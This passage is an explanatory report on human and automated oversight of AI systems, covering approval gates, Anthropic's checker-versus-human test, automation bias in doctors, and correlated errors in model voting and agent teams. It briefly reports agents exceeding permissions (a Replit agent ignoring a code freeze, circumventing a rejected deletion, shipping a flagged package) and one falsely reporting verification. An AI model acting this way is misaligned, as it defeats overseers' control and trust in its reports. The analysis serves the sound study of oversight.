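*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists the preconditions for a person to monitor an AI system and intervene. For monitoring, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must be able to detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, the overseer must be capable of acting, and a suitable action must be feasible. The framework also requires organisations to explicitly assign and train overseers.

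| Need | What to ask | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Has someone given this person the job and trained them for it? | A Patriot crew practises routines but not doubtful classifications |
| Information | Do the signs of trouble arrive in time, and can the person notice and understand them? | The Uber vehicle delays its braking without alerting the operator |
| Authority | May the person act, and are they willing to? | A building engineer has to reach a manager before switching off AI control |
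| A working means of intervention | Is there an action that would still help? | A stop button halts an agent after it has deleted the table |

Information is the need that organisations can most easily believe they have met, because a dashboard may contain the crucial reading but bury it among fifty others. The framework treats monitoring as detecting a signal among other readings, so someone has to choose how much evidence justifies stepping in. If the cooling plant's alarm sounds at 7.5 °C instead of 8 °C, the engineer gains a few minutes but will also respond to more harmless changes, and may start ignoring the alarm.

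Whether staff are willing to stop a system matters as much as whether they are formally allowed to. An employer may give them permission but reward them for how much work they get through. Employees then lose something each time they intervene, while most failures to intervene have no visible consequence.

Adding a second overseer doesn't automatically help. In a hiring example, the framework's developers found a risk that two overseers would each leave the checking to the other. When Uber returned to two operators, it avoided some of this problem by making the one in the driver's seat responsible only for watching the road and taking control.

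The developers applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed unclear duties and hidden dependencies. They did not measure whether overseers who meet the preconditions catch more errors, so the preconditions are more useful for identifying why an overseer would fail than for proving that oversight will work.

They also recommend slower layers of oversight, in which other people look for patterns across many cases and change the system or how people work with it. Uber's supervisors already had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it. Reviewing recordings could not have stopped the SUV that evening, but the NTSB noted that regular reviews could have uncovered violations such as phone use.

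## Outputs that a person must approve

Someone who watches a running system has to notice a problem in time to stop it. An *approval gate* removes that deadline by blocking an action until someone approves it, but that person may still make the wrong decision. In a test published in August 2026, 1,053 people were each asked to approve or refuse a dangerous command, and 910 approved it.

### How an approval gate works

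In the cooling plant, the steps might be:

1. *Proposal.* The AI system outputs 7 °C and sends it to the gate's software instead of the chiller.
2. *Hold.* The software stores the proposal, and the chiller stays at its current 6 °C.
3. *Display.* The engineer sees the target (chiller 2), the change (from 6 to 7 °C) and the reason (the cooling load is falling).
4. *Response.* The engineer approves, edits or rejects the proposal, or doesn't respond.
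5. *Execution.* After a yes, a separate program sends the setting to the chiller.
6. *Record.* The software logs what the engineer saw, who answered and what the chiller then did.

The program that carries out the action should be the only one with the password to the chiller's controls. If the AI system had the password too, it could change the setting without approval. Lemkin's code freeze had this weakness, because the Replit agent could run commands on the database whether or not he agreed.

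*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* proposes handling approvals through a service that all of an organisation's agents share, so that each application doesn't need its own approval rules. An agent sends the service its proposed action, the state of the task, its confidence and any constraints. The service identifies who is responsible, such as a manager for a payment, and contacts that person by text message, email or dashboard. It can also answer some requests automatically by rule, so its reply states whether a person or an automated process made the decision. An organisation should count human and automated decisions separately if it wants to measure how much its staff review.

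A proposal can go out of date while it waits for approval. A setting of 7 °C that suits the load at two o'clock may be too warm by five, so the gate should cancel the proposal after a set time and make the AI system calculate a new one. An expired proposal must count as rejected, because otherwise the gate would be a veto window, where outputs are carried out unless a person objects. Rejection by default can still cause harm. For example, if the AI system proposes closing a leaking valve and nobody answers, the leak continues.

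If the engineer edits the proposal to 6.5 °C, no software has checked the new number yet, so it should go through the same automatic limits as the AI system's own outputs. The AI system must not be able to alter the action after the engineer approves it. The executing program should run exactly the version that the engineer saw.

After a reviewer rejects an action, the agent still has the same goal. An agent refused permission to delete a table might try emptying it instead. Giving a short reason, such as "keep all customer records", rules out more of these alternatives than a rejection alone. The software also needs to limit repeated attempts, because a tired reviewer could eventually approve one.

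### What the reviewer sees

The effect of a software command is often harder to see than that of a change from 6 to 7 °C, which an engineer can judge at a glance. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed commands but not what they would do to the files (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

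Sometimes the person approving a command needs a fact that the command doesn't contain. The website scalex.dev ran an informal online game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands, and reported the results in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Players disagreed about some prompts because the answer depended on the user's computer. For example, reading a certain settings file is harmless unless the developer keeps passwords in it.

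Showing reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who were shown a long record of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. Asking staff how confident they feel could therefore be a misleading way to test a new approval screen.

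### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval with an automated checker. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

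The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its checker, a separate AI classifier that allows or blocks each command. The checker blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The remaining cells of this table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
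|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the checker would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands. Adding human approval would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed the same. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not state in the post whether the vendor assigned the timing at random.

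Anthropic's data shows a similar pattern among real users, who approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. The same users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. However, about half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Commands that run this way are executed directly, even though the product has an approval step.

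### Limits of the test

The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The rate for working developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the test measures how often the group caught such commands but not how much individual testers differed. A few might catch nearly every dangerous command while most catch none, which would matter to a company choosing its reviewers. The commands were also obvious, so the test doesn't measure how well the testers or the checker would handle subtle dangers.

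The post does not give the checker's false-alarm rate. This rate matters because a checker that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a denial, but Anthropic does not report how many of those denials were correct.

Anthropic also sells the product, chose the test and published the results in an announcement that made the checker the default. Its other main comparison also favors the checker but is weaker evidence. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. An AI model graded the harm, and the sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

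The players in the scalex.dev game missed about one threat in three, far fewer than Anthropic's testers did. The game's commands may have been easier to judge. Its players also only had to judge commands, while the testers were in the middle of a coding task, which is closer to how people encounter approval prompts at work.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used the checker by default. The programmer Simon Willison points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with the test only if people review a few important changes much more carefully than they review the hundredth routine prompt.

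### Ten thousand proposals

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 50 are dangerous, and the catch rates from Anthropic's test apply.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Dangerous proposals stopped | Dangerous proposals let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Person, overall | 13.6% | About 7 | About 43 |
| Person, early in a session | 17% | 8 or 9 | 41 or 42 |
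| Automated checker | 89% | 44 or 45 | 5 or 6 |

A person who took ten seconds per proposal would spend almost 28 hours reviewing them and would stop about seven dangerous actions. Even a reviewer who stayed as alert as the testers were at the start would let more than 40 through.

The checker's false alarms could outnumber its successes. If it wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless proposals (an assumed rate), it would stop about 100 of them along with the 44 or 45 dangerous ones. Someone would then have to sort through the blocked actions, most of them harmless. A catch rate therefore means little unless the false-alarm rate is also reported.

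### Automation bias among doctors

The testers' behaviour fits a long line of research on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error it produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An approval gate gives people a chance to avoid errors of commission, but it does little about errors of omission, because no prompt appears when the AI system fails to propose an action it should have.

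Expertise does not remove the bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
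|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The AI product was fictional, so the experiment measured only how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine.

Training doesn't remove the bias either. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for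 the others, and the difference after adjustment was 14 percentage points.

That average includes three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors never saw the planted errors, and the effect on those who did may have been larger. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it measures the harm of wrong advice compared with correct advice but doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

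Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did make that comparison. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI system. But they also replaced correct estimates of their own with wrong ones after seeing bad advice, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. The AI system's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did.

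An AI system's advice can improve the average result and still introduce new errors. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would overlook the patients whom a doctor misdiagnosed because of the advice but would have diagnosed correctly without it.

### Reviewers who follow their own preferences

Reviewers can also fail by overruling good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how European Commission researchers studied this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans.

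The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which was which. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. With the discriminatory system, their choices shifted against women and Italians. But even when a system graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

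Caseworkers in public agencies also use AI outputs selectively. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report a field experiment in which caseworkers at public employment agencies received predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed. The agencies wanted them to put more effort into people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their beliefs and behaviour, but not in the way the agencies intended.

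As with interruptions of coding agents, the rejection rate alone doesn't show how well human approval works. A reviewer who rejects a third of all proposals may be catching mistakes or acting on prejudice.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, much as someone does when approving an AI system's output. The results are reported as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

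| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, AI advice helped people, but whichever of the two was better would have done better still without the other. The exception was tasks on which people were the stronger party. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns, with the same screen and an AI system of the same accuracy:

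| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI system is wrong. The bird-watchers could correct many of its mistakes and accept its help on birds they didn't know. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they often overruled the system when it was right.

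The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since, so people now perform worse than AI on more tasks, and the discouraging finding applies to those tasks. But most of the experiments measured average performance, and an approval gate may exist only to prevent a few disasters. A gate that made an agent's ordinary work slightly worse could still be worthwhile if its reviewers reliably caught the disasters. Anthropic's test directly measured reviewers' ability to do this and found little of it.

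Approval by a person protects against errors only if that person can recognise them. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether laypeople can tell good predictions from bad ones and found that they mostly couldn't. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases, and most saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk in one of five formats. Participants couldn't accurately judge the algorithm's performance or their own in any of the formats. They also didn't rely on the algorithm more when its predictions were better, except in the loan cases when they saw explanations.

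The participants were not judges or loan officers, which may have affected the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that fitted their normal work. Several of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers.

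*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI system gave wrong advice on an easy case, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds. The data would also fit a figure anywhere from about 20% to 80%. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and most of them still followed wrong suggestions.

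### Fewer and larger decisions

The most obvious way to keep approval from becoming routine is to ask for it less often. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands, which suggests that people think harder about larger decisions. This doesn't prove that they catch more errors, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends that an agent confirm the goal and scope before it starts. It also suggests setting rules by risk, so that low-risk actions run automatically, risky ones need approval, and some are never allowed. The study hypothesizes that people review less closely as prompts accumulate, but leaves testing this to later research. The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports the hypothesis.

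Suppose software sorts the 10,000 proposals by risk, lets 9,500 run and sends 500 to a person. If all 50 dangerous proposals are among the 500, one in ten is now dangerous instead of one in 200, and the reviewer can spend twenty times as long on each. But if the software wrongly labels ten dangerous proposals as low-risk, those ten run without review. The reviewer would then have to catch seven of the other 40 to stop as many as a person reviewing all 10,000 would have.

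Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent's commands will stay within it. A user may agree to "clean up the test data", and the agent may later run a command that deletes a live table. The software needs to enforce limits on each command, such as allowing access to the test database only.

### Recording one's own judgment first

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI system's answer can compare the two instead of starting from the system's. In one of Green and Chen's conditions, participants made a prediction, then saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and more accurate predictions score higher.

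| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both settings, people did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's, although they still did worse than the algorithm alone. The improvement over just seeing the algorithm's prediction was small. Part of the improvement came from practice, because participants' first answers became better than those of people who never saw the algorithm.

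The change in racial bias was larger. When the algorithm rated a defendant as riskier than people otherwise would, participants who saw its prediction without first making their own moved about half way towards it for black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants. Having participants make their own prediction first reduced this difference by about four-fifths.

*Trusting the Tool* also lists deciding before seeing the AI's output among the methods that reduce over-reliance. This requires the reviewer to do the whole task, which is reasonable for a diagnosis or a loan decision, where the person could do the work unaided. But nobody will write their own version of each of an agent's several hundred commands.

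Explanations from the AI system, which seem like an easier alternative, didn't improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect across the experiments they analyzed. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task. An explanation that names the exact table a command will delete gives a reviewer something to check, unlike a fluent paragraph on why the deletion is sensible.

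### Planted test errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting harmless fake errors among real proposals and counting how many the reviewers stop. This rate can't be calculated from approval logs alone, because nobody knows how many real errors the reviewers missed. Anthropic's study used planted errors to measure the catch rate, but did not test whether reviewers who expect them become more careful. That effect is plausible, given that people are worse at detecting rare failures.

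One planted error per person is too few to assess an individual. A reviewer who stopped 5 of 20 planted errors would have a measured catch rate of 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The test should also count needless refusals, or reviewers could pass by refusing everything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a suitable mix in an experiment on agent permissions, with 11 actions that the task required and 7 that went beyond it.

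Telling reviewers how they did may help, but in Green and Chen's study, participants who learned the true outcome after every case became less accurate. After the first case, many shifted towards predicting 0% or 100%, as if an estimate of 30% were wrong whenever the defendant complied. Feedback on a planted error should be less misleading than feedback on a chance outcome, because a planted error has a definite right answer.

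### Time, effort and second opinions

Reviewers rely more on an AI system when they are rushed. Rosbach and colleagues found this when they put the pathologists under time pressure for half of the images. Bad advice did not overturn correct estimates more often under time pressure, although the resulting errors were larger. But more time alone is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, an average of more than twelve minutes each, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

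The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Many approval screens also make disagreeing harder, because they require a form to refuse an output but only one click to approve it. Since a reason for the refusal is useful to the agent, the screen could offer a few common reasons to click and make the written explanation optional.

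*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one remedy in a randomised trial. It gave 72 doctors six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, which combined the judgments of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

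The trial tested the accuracy figure and the coloured rating together, so it can't separate their effects. The rating helps by showing a doctor which of the six cases deserves a second look. But when the other models make the same mistake, a wrong recommendation can get a green rating, which could make the doctor even less likely to check it.

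## Several AI outputs combined into one decision

The coloured ratings in the doctors' trial combined the judgments of three AI models, but a doctor still made each diagnosis. Software can also combine AI outputs and act on the result by itself. There are three basic arrangements:

- *Parallel outputs.* Several systems work on the same question, and a rule such as a vote or a weighted average merges their answers.
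- *A chain.* Each system's output is the next system's input.
- *A proposer and a checker.* One system proposes an action, and another approves or rejects it.

(AI systems that never exchange outputs can also affect one another, for instance by running equipment in the same building, but then no rule combines their decisions.)

Merging outputs corrects an error in one of them only if another output covers the same thing. In the building that combines a proposed set-point with forecasts of cooling load and electricity price, only one output covers price, so an error in that forecast affects the temperature that the program sends to the chiller.

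Suppose the owner instead installed three models that each output a set-point, and one afternoon the outputs were 6.9, 7.1 and 11 °C. The average is about 8.3 °C, which is too warm for the plant to keep the building comfortable. The median, or middle value, is 7.1 °C, so a rule using the median would ignore the faulty output. Neither averaging nor taking the median would help if all three models had used readings from the same broken thermometer.

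### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three AI systems each judge whether an action is safe, and each is wrong in 10% of cases. The majority is wrong when at least two of them err. If their errors are independent, meaning that one system's error makes another's no more likely, exactly two err in 2.7% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three err in 0.1% (0.1³). The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, far fewer than the 10% for each system alone.

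Now suppose that 3 of each system's 10 percentage points come from a shared cause that makes all three fail together. In the other 97% of cases, each system errs independently about 7.2% of the time, and two or more of them err about 1.5% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong in 3% + 0.97 × 1.5%, or about 4.4%, of all cases. Adding more systems hardly helps, because they can't outvote the shared cause:

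| Systems voting | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.0% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result. As a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If a shared difficulty only lowers each voter's accuracy from 90% to 60%, a large enough committee would still get those cases right.

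The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a committee is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always fail together. In the example with the shared cause, ρ is about 0.28, so three systems are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten. The formula describes how much the vote share varies by chance, so it doesn't directly give the error rate.

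The error rate also depends on how the votes are combined. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters with a possible shared failure and compares a single count of all nine votes with a hierarchy in which three leads each collect three votes. If the voters are independent and each errs 10% of the time, and the leads pass on only their majority answers, the paper's formula gives an error rate of 0.23% for the hierarchy, compared with 0.09% for the single count. The hierarchy loses information because a lead reports a 2–1 result the same way as a 3–0 one.

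A stricter rule could require all three systems to approve an action. In the table, each system is assumed to misjudge 10% of dangerous actions and 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Errors | Dangerous actions approved | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three must approve | Independent | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Two of three must approve | With the shared cause | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| All three must approve | Independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
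| All three must approve | With the shared cause | 3.0% | 22.5% |

If errors are independent, requiring unanimity cuts wrong approvals by a factor of 28. With the shared cause, it cuts them only from 4.4% to 3.0%, while still blocking more than a fifth of safe actions. An organisation that assumed independence might therefore choose the wrong rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. An organisation could use the fitted model to choose a voting threshold when wrong approvals and wrong refusals are not equally harmful.

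### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers questioned the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, different people write several programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The best-known test of this method is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), in which 27 students at two US universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

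Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Or testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

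The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independence can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail.

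Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting again with writing many versions of the same program, because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Whether this improves reliability depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

### How often language models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies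 had built them. Combining the best models from three companies therefore doesn't provide three independent answers.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated systems would agree on them more often than they would by chance. The reason they agree doesn't affect the result of a vote. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs.

A majority vote can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models by majority vote and got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to tell which one. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority in about 98% of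 cases.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because sensible forecasters will all be wrong when something unlikely happens, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

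Asking one model the same question several times adds less than it seems to, because the model's errors can be correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies competition mathematics, calculates that eight attempts with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. It also concludes that telling the model to use a different strategy for each attempt doesn't work, and that using a more capable model helped more.

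If five of seven voters come from the same family of models, that family wins every vote on which its members agree. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes having each family vote internally and then cast a single vote. This helps only if the families differ in size and each is right more often than not. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) instead recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers, since many agents may give the same answer for the same bad reason.

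### Errors in a chain

In a chain, a single error can spoil the result. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and no step corrects an earlier one, every step is right in about 82% of ten-step chains (0.98¹⁰) and 67% of twenty-step chains. A check that caught and repaired half of the errors after each step would raise the ten-step figure to 90%.

When the steps in a chain fail for the same reasons, the chain is right more often than if they failed independently, which is the opposite of what happens in a vote. If every step failed on the same 2% of cases, the chain would get the other 98% right. The calculation also assumes that any error makes the final result wrong and doesn't affect how well later steps work. In practice, some mistakes don't change the result, while a false statement early on can cause errors in every later step.

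*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later stages did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the chain produced a confident estimate anyway. In another of the paper's cases, letting agents criticise each other's answers led the group to abandon a correct minority view.

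### How teams of agents spread or catch errors

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of agent teams at work and identified 14 types of failure. They sorted these into poor system design, breakdowns between agents and inadequate checking of results. In one breakdown, an agent had the required format for a username but didn't send it to the agent that was logging in. The second agent didn't request it, and its login attempts kept failing.

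Many of the teams included a checking agent, but its checks were often superficial. One team's chess program passed review because the code compiled, although no check had tested it against the rules of chess. Adding a check of the task's overall goal raised one system's success rate by 15.6%. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

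Newer models have a similar weakness, however. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents using 2026 models worked for different people or organisations, and found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages itself. Checks happened only when the software required them, for example through an automatic comparison of two results.

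In another run, an agent flagged a malicious software package with the message "BLOCK", but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. Like Lemkin's code freeze, the message was only text and could not stop the release. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic labelling and may have missed some behaviour, so their study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

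*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team on six sets of tasks, giving each arrangement a similar amount of computing. The table shows average success rates overall and on two of the sets.

| Arrangement | All tasks | Financial analysis | Planning in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
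| Separate agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | About 55% | 17.0% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Teams of agents did well at financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another read the news. They did badly at planning, where each step depends on the last. A single agent crafted an item in the game by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

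Teams whose agents or coordinator cross-checked the work made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams without such checks made 4.6% more. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in unchecked teams and 4.4-fold under a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Task failures rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

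The study's most robust finding was that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved since then, so a single agent may now be the better choice for more kinds of work.

### Why a team can be less careful than one agent

A team can also fail because each agent does its own part and none checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal, and no solution could fully meet both, so the agents had to decide how to balance them.

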